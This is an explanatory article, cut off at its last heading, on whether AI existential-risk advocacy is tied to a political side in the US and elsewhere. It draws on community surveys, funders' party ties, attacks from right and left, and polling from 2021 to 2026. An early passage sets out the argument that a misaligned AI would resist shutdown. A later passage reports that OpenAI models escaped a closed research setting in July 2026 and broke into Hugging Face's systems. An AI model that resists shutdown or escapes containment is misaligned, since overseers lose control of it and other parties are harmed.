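# Existential-Risk Advocacy and Political Sides in Different Countries

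## What it means for a cause to belong to a political side

Existential-risk advocacy is the organised effort to persuade the public, companies or governments to reduce risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Most of that effort now concerns artificial intelligence. People in some countries see it as the project of one political camp, while in others it draws support from several camps. Explaining this difference requires distinguishing the several things people mean when they say a cause belongs to a political side, because those things do not always occur together.

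Advocates warn that companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, and that nobody has a dependable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. They argue that a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist a shutdown, since a shutdown would stop it from reaching those goals. If it were also more capable than its operators, they might never regain control, and humanity could die out or survive with no further say in its own future. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that even a machine far more capable than any human would have no inborn drive to preserve itself.

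### From a mailing list to the midterms

The warning about AI began among people who at first wanted to speed up the technology. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces it to about 1995 and the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. The guide discloses that Justen's employer takes money from a major funder of AI safety work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, became a prominent voice on the list, and in 1998 still called for reaching the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, as fast as possible. By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but never found a satisfying answer. Readers of Yudkowsky's later blog formed LessWrong, an online community for people interested in clear reasoning. The Extropian list also included Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, so the warning and part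 of the industry have common origins.

Existential-risk advocacy also has roots in Oxford philosophy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its members first focused on extreme poverty, but some came to hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, a view known as longtermism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) links this view to AI on the grounds that extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and that many longtermists regard AI as this century's leading source of that risk. It adds that doubts about AI catastrophe weaken the argument, making work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. Those causes have political constituencies of their own.

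The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up a Cambridge centre on existential risk in 2012, according to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy organisation, was founded in 2014 and received $10 million from Elon Musk for research. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI risk an official focus in 2016. By Justen's figures, it has since put more than $530 million into the field.

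Few people outside these circles took notice until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Future of Life Institute then called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and on 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. It named "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said they wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about. The statement proposed no policy and did not explain how extinction would happen, so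 people who disagreed about remedies could sign it. Some newspapers suspected the executives of seeking publicity, or regulation that suited them.

By 2026 the warning had reached a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described advocates courting science educators and other online creators. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration brought 1.6 million. In September, *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) reported on parents who wondered whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the American midterm elections in November as the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. Super PACs focused mainly on AI spent $72.3 million on those elections. Super PACs are American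 committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but not in coordination with candidates.

Two days after the vote, Kleinman (2026) announced in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, that "the pro-human movement is winning". The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, they note that more voters cited other matters, such as corruption and the cost of living, and that AI's effect on the results is unclear. The poll also does not separate existential risk from other concerns about AI, so a voter who objects to a local data centre counts towards the 56% just as much as one who fears extinction.

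### The camps in the debate

AI safety is the research and policy camp that worries about severe harm or loss of control from advanced AI, and most existential-risk advocates belong to it. Many definitions limit the field to catastrophe, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophe and other harms. Since 2023, the camp has also taken up job loss and the concentration of power.

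The AI ethics camp prioritises present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. It formed in the mid-2010s around research on biased facial recognition and sentencing software. In 2023, many of its members objected that speculative dangers were drawing attention away from people AI was already hurting.

Advocates of fast development argue that delay leads to lost lives and missed discoveries, and that regulation protects large, established companies. Their most powerful group in the United States is the tech right, made up of investors, founders and officials who are allied with the American right and favour light regulation. They have pressed for pre-emption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws.

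AI populists, who may be on the left or the right, present AI as a conflict between ordinary people and powerful companies. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, separates "MAGA populists" from other AI populists and counts six factions in all. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counts three. The numbers differ because analysts devised these groupings, which have no formal membership. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, examine stereotypes of the safety and ethics camps and find both real similarities and real differences between the two. None of the camps is a political party, and their members may vote for anyone.

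### Four things people mean by "partisan"

When someone calls AI risk a left-wing or right-wing cause, they may be describing the political views and voting habits of the people who staff, fund and lead the campaigns. Surveys of those people, donation records and career histories can help test that claim, but they do not measure public opinion. A movement of liberals can persuade conservatives, and having members in every party does not guarantee that a movement will persuade anyone.

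A cause's political label is the belief, among the public or politicians, that the cause belongs to one party or side. This belief may be false. To measure it, researchers have to ask people which side they associate with the cause. Articles and speeches by critics are evidence that somebody is applying the label, but they do not show how many people accept it.

The opinion gap is the percentage-point difference between two parties' supporters, or between liberals and conservatives, on one survey question. It can be measured only if both groups answer the same question. The wording matters a good deal, because a gap on "regulating AI" may not resemble a gap on extinction.

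Votes, bills, platforms and executive orders show how politicians divide, and the division can fall within a party. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a split between conservatives who want to restrict data centres and children's access to chatbots and others who want AI development to move quickly. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus looking for allies on surveillance among right-wing libertarians. A recorded vote is firm evidence of what a politician did but poor evidence of why, since one bill may involve children, jobs and states' rights.

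Suppose a country has two parties, Harbour and Meadow, with 50 seats each in parliament. A bill would require companies to get a licence before they train the most powerful AI systems.

| Invented country | Harbour | Meadow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who favour the bill | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Legislators who vote for it | 48 of 50 (96%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 90 points |

The bill passes by 51 votes to 49. The two parties' voters don't differ on it, but their politicians are almost completely divided. This can happen if Meadow's voters choose their party for its tax policy and never punish it over AI, while its donors or leadership oppose the bill. Newspapers report the vote, and soon seven in ten citizens tell pollsters that licensing is "a Harbour idea", even though Meadow's voters support it too. The campaigners behind the bill might mostly support neither party.

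In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry*, Wilkins (2026) says that large majorities of both American parties' voters want a tougher line, but politicians of both parties are unwilling to take it. If that is right, the important gap in September 2026 was between voters and their representatives, and no measure of the difference between parties would detect it.

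Election results are the hardest evidence to classify. Gage reports that every candidate two populist super PACs opposed in the 2026 general election lost, but cautions that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Such a result may influence how politicians behave, but it cannot by itself show what voters think about AI.

### How the measures affect one another

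The opinion gap in the invented country may not stay at zero. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters use to form their own view. If Meadow's leaders spend two years attacking the licensing law and support for it among their voters falls to 40%, a gap of 20 points opens although nobody has learned anything new about AI. In this case, the politicians divide before the voters do. A single poll cannot show whether voters adopted their party's position or chose the party because of it, so researchers test the effect of cues with experiments in which randomly chosen participants learn a party's position and others do not.

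Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the others. In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan (2013) reports that American voters consistently trust Republicans more on national security and crime, and Democrats more on education and the environment. This differs from an opinion gap, because supporters of both parties may want the same thing and still agree on which party would deliver it. Egan's findings suggest that ownership could both help and hurt a cause. Parties prioritize the issues they own in lawmaking and spending, but they neither perform better on them nor offer more popular policies, and they tend to be so rigid on these issues that they ignore what citizens want.

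Framing means presenting an issue through a chosen concern, such as jobs, national security or extinction. ControlAI helped make a video titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which uses the extinction frame. The same frame can support opposing policies. Justen observes that American safety advocates want strict limits on chip exports in order to beat China, while the tech right wants to sell chips freely for the same reason. A frame may also extend a party's ownership of one issue to another. American voters favour Republicans on security, so experiments can test whether presenting AI as a security matter leads an audience to trust Republicans more on AI.

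### Left and right in different party systems

"Left" and "right" mean different things in different countries, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. Among Americans, traditional views on culture tend to go with free-market views on the economy. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) tested whether that holds elsewhere, using surveys of 325,802 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. It paired three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's work) with two economic ones (on welfare and on private ownership of business). Depending on the pair, the American-style combination appeared as a significant correlation in 7.4% to 20.8% of nations, and the opposite combination, cultural right with economic left, in 34.0% to 58.0%.

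The average correlations were small (the largest was −0.058), so most people's views on one subject poorly predict their views on the other. Malka and colleagues interpret the pattern as a contrast between wanting protection and wanting freedom. They also give political science's usual explanation for the American bundle, which is that politicians package positions to build coalitions and attentive citizens learn the package from them.

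The study did not cover AI, but its findings apply to AI restrictions, which are a form of economic intervention that many people want for cultural reasons, such as protecting children or religious life. Someone who wants both economic and cultural protection has two reasons to favor these restrictions, but no obvious party to support in a system where one party is free-market and traditionalist and the other is interventionist and liberal.

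The number of parties also matters. Two large parties have only one gap between them, but five parties form ten pairs, so the analyst has to choose which gap to report. Suppose, in another invented example, that support for an AI law is 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 30% among the supporters of five parties. The gap is 5 points between the two most supportive groups and 40 points between the most and least supportive. The larger gap may have no effect on legislation if the party at 30% is small and outside government, but it may have a considerable effect if a coalition needs that party's votes.

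The calculation cannot be done in a one-party state because there are no rival parties' supporters to compare, but people there still differ in their political opinions. In *China's Ideological Spectrum*, Pan and Xu analysed 460,532 responses to a 50-question online survey of Chinese respondents from 2012 to 2014. Those who preferred authoritarian institutions also tended to favour state intervention in the economy, traditional values and nationalism, while those who preferred democracy leaned towards free markets and looser social norms. Both groupings differ from the usual American pattern, in which support for free markets tends to go with traditional values.

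The bundles were also loose. A single dimension predicted about 70% of answers correctly, considerably less than in the United States. Opinion did not split into supporters and opponents of the regime, since people who wanted political reform often liked the government's market reforms, and people who disliked the market reforms often liked the government's authority. The respondents had chosen to take part, so Pan and Xu reweighted the data to make the sample more representative. Later surveys, summarised in Stanford SCCEI's *Is there a Political “Left” or “Right” in China?*, found that individuals' answers were stable over a year.

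An American opinion gap therefore measures how far the followers of two particular coalitions have moved apart in response to cues from those coalitions. The same number for Germany would not show which parties it compares. In China, the nearest substitutes are differences by region, income or attitude to the market, and a researcher who found a large one would learn about class or geography, not about parties.

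## The politics of the advocates and the labels their critics use

Critics on the American right call existential-risk advocates left-wing, while critics on the left have called them libertarians and apologists for big technology companies. Effective altruists and LessWrong readers, two communities that supplied many of the advocates, regularly survey themselves, and the results provide some evidence of the advocates' actual politics.

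### What the communities' own surveys found

A survey of effective altruists, run every year or two, had 2,078 respondents in 2024. About 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre and 4.5% leaned right, while 7.3% chose libertarian, a separate option. Nobody knows how closely the respondents resemble the whole movement, because it has no membership list to sample from and less committed members probably answer less often. Even so, sampling problems are unlikely to explain a left-to-right ratio of more than 15 to one.

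Youth does not explain much of the leftward lean either. In one survey round, 77% of American respondents leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, whereas 31% of Generation Z Americans were Democrats and 17% were Republicans, with the rest independent. The movement has drifted slightly towards the centre. Among people whose answers the organisers could match across the two most recent surveys, 27% of those who chose "left" in 2022 chose "centre-left" in 2024. Only six of the 574 who had been on the left, centre-left or centre moved to the right of centre.

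LessWrong has a much larger libertarian minority. The figures below come from four of its surveys. Libertarians were the largest group in only one of them, *2022 Survey Results*.

| Year | Respondents | Liberal | Social democrat | Libertarian | Conservatives (number of people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 27.7% | 38.9% | 25.2% | 67 |
| 2022 | 186 | 27.3% | 16.4% | 33.9% | 3 |
| 2023 | 558 | 32.3% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 10 |
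| 2024 | 279 | 36.4% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 13 |

Libertarians led by 11 people in 2022, a margin that chance could easily produce in so small a group. Their lead also depended on how the questionnaire divided the left. Liberals, social democrats, socialists and greens together made up about half of that year's answers, and with communists they made up 63% in 2024. When the organisers replaced "socialist" with "social democratic" in 2014 but kept the same description, about 8% of respondents seem to have switched to it from "liberal". Across the surveys, roughly a quarter to a third of respondents are consistently libertarians and very few are conservatives.

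Most people in both samples do not work on AI risk. In 2024, only 15% of LessWrong's respondents worked in or studied AI. A 2024 survey by AE Studio gives a closer approximation. The company, which does its own research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who did not do such research. It recruited them through posts on the two communities' forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each response. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative.

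The 25-point difference between the two groups matters because the effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. A critic who cites the movement's left-wing majority is therefore partly describing people who give to malaria charities. The researchers leaned left by a smaller margin and valued liberty more. Both groups placed little value on tradition.

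All of these surveys miss a good part of the advocacy. A lobbyist who left a Republican senator's office to work for an AI safety group has little reason to fill in a LessWrong questionnaire, and the same is true of many people in newer campaigns. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for about a dozen online creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. The surveys cover the communities where the cause began, so they become less informative as it recruits elsewhere.

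### The party ties of funders and staff

Large donations show ties to both parties. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, announced $20 million in 2016 for groups working to elect Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation paid for AI safety work until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, was among the largest Democratic donors in that year's elections. Another FTX executive gave heavily to Republicans, and Bankman-Fried later said that his own undisclosed gifts to Republicans were about as large as his public ones to Democrats.

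Some of the movement's early backers also supported Republicans. The investor Peter Thiel supported Yudkowsky's research institute in the 2000s and spoke for Donald Trump at the 2016 Republican convention. Elon Musk, an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024. But Thiel has since turned against the advocates, and Musk founded his own AI company, so the movement's largest continuing donor is someone who supports Democrats.

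The best-documented staff ties are between the Biden administration and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and promised to take more care over safety than their rivals. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, and Tarun Chhabra, who served on its National Security Council, both later worked with the company. So did Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano moved into government, joining that institute in 2024. Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

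Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that every major AI company hires from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior former officials of the Trump administration. Both accounts can be true. A company that wants influence in Washington will recruit from whichever administration has just left office, so its hires are better evidence of whom it wants to influence than of how its staff vote.

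### The attack from the right

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a talk about AI's dangers, Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

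Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. They say that Anthropic frightens the public, frightened legislators pass demanding rules, and only a company of Anthropic's size can afford to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same argument, saying that anyone with so much money in the AI race deserves some scepticism when calling for tighter control. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have extended the accusation to AI safety advocates in general, whom they call "doomers".

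Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most important donors, were early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer notes. They could therefore profit from rules that enriched the company.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported, makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei replied that the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

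Because of the exemption, the law cannot crush small companies in the way Sacks describes, although it could still burden a mid-sized challenger more than Anthropic. If compliance cost $10 million a year, to use an invented figure, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and about 0.14% for Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing. Publishing a safety procedure also costs much less than obtaining a licence, so the same defence would not automatically apply to a stricter law.

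The dispute resumed in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks compared an AI regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China pressed ahead. Amodei said that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed down the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them.

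Sacks's second objection does not depend on anyone's motives. Sacks argues that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and that rules restricting who may build or release it would concentrate power in one or two companies and the government. Amodei partly agrees, writing that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing power it needs, and that rules should leave room for models that anyone can download. An advocate who fears extinction faces a harder choice, because wide distribution protects people against a domineering company but also makes a dangerous system harder to recall.

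The capture charge is weakest against advocates who want development to stop. A halt on work towards superintelligence would end the main project of Anthropic and its competitors. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed supported pausing or slowing AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about the technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates were not raising the alarm to help the companies. But he also saw a real risk that many in the movement were "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

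The charge is partisan because it alleges ties to the Biden administration. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Critics on the right argue that people from effective altruist circles influenced the order and helped staff the bodies that carried it out, and that officials then moved to the company that stood to benefit. The career moves are documented. They show that the two groups knew and trusted each other, but this would also be expected if an administration new to the subject hired from the few people who had studied it. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

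Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei responded by citing a study in which the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, rated the company's main model as less politically biased than most of its competitors.

In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" and "woke" company and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out, according to *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026). *Pentagon declares Anthropic AI 'supply chain risk to national security'* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions on how the government could use its technology, partly over concerns about surveillance of American citizens. A voter who followed the news could easily have concluded that "AI safety"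 was left-wing, even though this dispute was over military contracts and had nothing to do with extinction.

### The attack from the left

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in facial recognition, and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the left's critique most fully in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these seven ideologies share people, funders and a vision of a technological utopia, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. As part of their evidence, they note that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

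Gebru and Torres hold that the same utopian vision drives both the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task, and many of the people warning about it. They argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so engineers cannot specify the conditions under which to test it. They want researchers to build systems for particular tasks instead. Meanwhile, they argue, the promise of saving humanity helps companies escape responsibility for exploited workers and discriminatory products.

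Advocates reply that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, and that a machine could escape human control even if the first people to worry about it held objectionable views. They also object that the acronym groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who want governments to forbid it. Yudkowsky, for instance, called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

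The historical part of the critique has some merit, since the warning about AI did begin on the Extropian mailing list. But the critique is a poor guide to what an advocate will propose today. Someone in the "bundle" may want AGI next year or never, and Gebru and Torres are closer to Yudkowsky on whether to build it at all than either side tends to admit.

Some critics also charge that talk of extinction serves the industry. They argue that it attracts investors by making a company's product seem very powerful, and that it distracts regulators from the harm the product does now by pointing them to a distant catastrophe. Members of the ethics camp objected when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, including Gebru and three researchers who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of language models.

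Some investors do not believe the warnings help them. According to Kahn, Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings were feeding public hostility to AI and making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei denied that the warnings were the main cause and blamed a lack of trust. Companies and their backers also fund super PACs to fight "doomers", which they would not do if they regarded the warnings as free advertising. The hype argument may still hold for a company raising money in 2023, when few voters were following the issue, or for Anthropic, whose reputation for caution helps it sell its products.

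The accusation that existential-risk advocacy hides present harms is partly a claim about public attention, which researchers have tested in experiments, and partly a claim about money and political access. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit focused on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised the field. In Hickok's view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention. This complaint would still apply even if videos about extinction never made people forget about discrimination.

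Advocates answer that loss of control is no longer hypothetical. Kahn recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the closed setting where researchers were running them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then halted part of its training for two weeks. Such an incident is far less severe than extinction, but it is a present harm, and the remedies the ethics camp has long requested, such as outside scrutiny and legal liability, would apply to it.

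### How well the labels fit

"Left-wing" accurately describes most members of the founding communities, but it describes their proposals less well. Making companies disclose their safety procedures or wait for permission is economic intervention, which in the United States usually appeals more to Democrats. But the safety camp also routinely asks for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Amodei says he and the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley agree on this.

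The label "libertarian" fits a substantial minority of LessWrong's readers and the movement's early history, but advocates who want the state to decide which computer programs a company may create are asking for something libertarians ordinarily oppose. The libertarian case in this debate comes mostly from Sacks, Baker and their allies. Amodei described Baker as typical of Silicon Valley libertarians who see every regulation as a brake on technology.

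The label "right-wing" has the least support in the surveys, where conservatives and others on the right always make up less than a tenth of respondents. Critics who use it usually mean that the movement serves wealthy technologists, a claim about interests that could be true even if all of them voted Democratic. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the wider argument as having many competing voices instead of two sides.

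Effective altruists themselves disagree about the label. When asked in one of their surveys what they disliked about the movement, a small number mentioned its politics. About twice as many of these respondents found it too left-wing or "woke" as found it too capitalist.

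## American opinion polls from 2021 to 2026

Most existential-risk advocates lean left, but in 2021 Republicans were more uneasy about AI than Democrats. The two parties were about equally worried in 2025, and by September 2026 Democrats and liberals were clearly more worried than Republicans and conservatives. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, it ranged from 1 to 24 points, depending on the date and the question.

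### Concern about AI in daily life

The longest series comes from the non-partisan Pew Research Center, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists every round. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest round, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents. The 2021 question began by describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech, so comparisons with that year are a little less reliable.

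Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but concern within each party has changed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June 2025, in a Pew sample of 5,023 adults. In 2023 the figures were 46% and 59%. Republican concern therefore fell by nine points in two years, while Democratic concern rose by five. As in most of Pew's work, each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

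Democrats moved more than Republicans between 2021 and 2025, although Republicans moved more in the last two years of that period. The Democratic share rose from 31% to 51% over the four years. Tech Brew (2025) puts Republicans about 15 points above Democrats in 2021, so the Republican share ended the period only a few points higher than it began.

Age accounts for some of this, but probably not much. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 52% and then to 47%. Young adults lean Democratic, so the two trends overlap. Suppose the share of under-30s is ten percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share of over-50s is ten points lower. Between 2023 and 2025, concern rose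 by 5 points among under-30s and fell by about 6 among over-50s, a difference of 11. Age would then explain about a tenth of that difference, or roughly one of the 14 points by which the party gap moved.

Pew's question covers everything from job losses to irritating chatbots, so it cannot show how many people fear extinction.

### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov, a polling company, asks people how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults and found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. In November, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults and the total was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 that used almost the same words and got 36%. Worry about extinction seems to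 have fallen for a while after the first wave of publicity.

By September 2026, worry about AI ending humanity had returned, mainly among liberals. The figures below come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 point |
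| Liberals minus conservatives | −3 points | +17 points | 20 points |

The gap shifted by 20 points, from conservatives being slightly more concerned to liberals being much more concerned. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points, while conservatives' fell by one. More than four in ten conservatives were still worried in September 2026, about as many as before the subject became politically prominent. For advocates who want support from both sides, this is a better sign than a ten-point rise among liberals and a ten-point fall among conservatives would have been.

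Chance is unlikely to explain a shift this large. If each group had about 350 respondents in each year, as is typical in a survey of 1,100 people, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 10 points either way. The conservatives' one-point fall is too small to distinguish from chance.

Events during this period may still have affected conservatives' views. If overall worry really did dip in 2024, conservatives' worry may have dipped too and then recovered, which a comparison of the two end years would miss. AI also became far more capable over this period, and warnings about it grew much louder. If that would ordinarily have raised concern everywhere, something held it down among conservatives. President Trump's support for the industry is one possible reason, but no poll of this kind can isolate its effect. The respondents also differed between the two dates, and because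 people choose the label "liberal" for themselves, some may have adopted or dropped it since 2023.

### Party gaps in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Democrats and Republicans were nearly equally concerned about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest ratings. The report came out in June 2026, but the interviews took place in October 2025, so it should not count as evidence about opinion in summer 2026. Its summary puts the share of Republicans who expect AI to be at least somewhat beneficial at 84.2%, about ten points above Democrats, but this looks like a mistake, because the detailed table gives about 75.5% for both parties. A Clearer Thinking study from October 2025 also found that political alignment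 had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

Party differences were easier to find in 2026. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they worried that any technology would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they did. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Independents were the most negative group, with 64% viewing it unfavourably, which suggests that dislike of AI was not simply a Democratic attitude.

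The most detailed party figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. In the summer round, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years. The shares who said the government had done too little to regulate AI were 80% and 58%.

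The widest partisan gap on how serious AI's risks are appeared in a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

| Fieldwork | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
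| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is highly risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Worried that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
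| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The gap between two percentages has a larger margin of error than either percentage. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) gives margins of 2.9 points for Republicans and 2.7 for Democrats in a Pew survey of 3,554 adults, so the margin for the difference between the parties is about 4 points. The gaps of one and two points in the table are therefore consistent with zero. Annenberg's five-point gap is too, because its sample was less than half the size of Pew's, which makes its margin wider.

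National figures also limit how far apart the parties can be. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In Pew's July survey, Republicans and those who lean Republican made up 43% of adults. If Quinnipiac's sample had the same share, and if all of the 14% who did not support the standards were Republicans, 67% of Republicans would still have supported them. Majorities of both parties therefore almost certainly supported the standards.

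By the same reasoning, the moderate national majority concerned about extinction is much weaker evidence of cross-party agreement than a large majority for a policy. A Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If the remaining 27% were all Republicans, which is possible in principle, only 37% of Republicans would share the concern.

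### Why the polls give different answers

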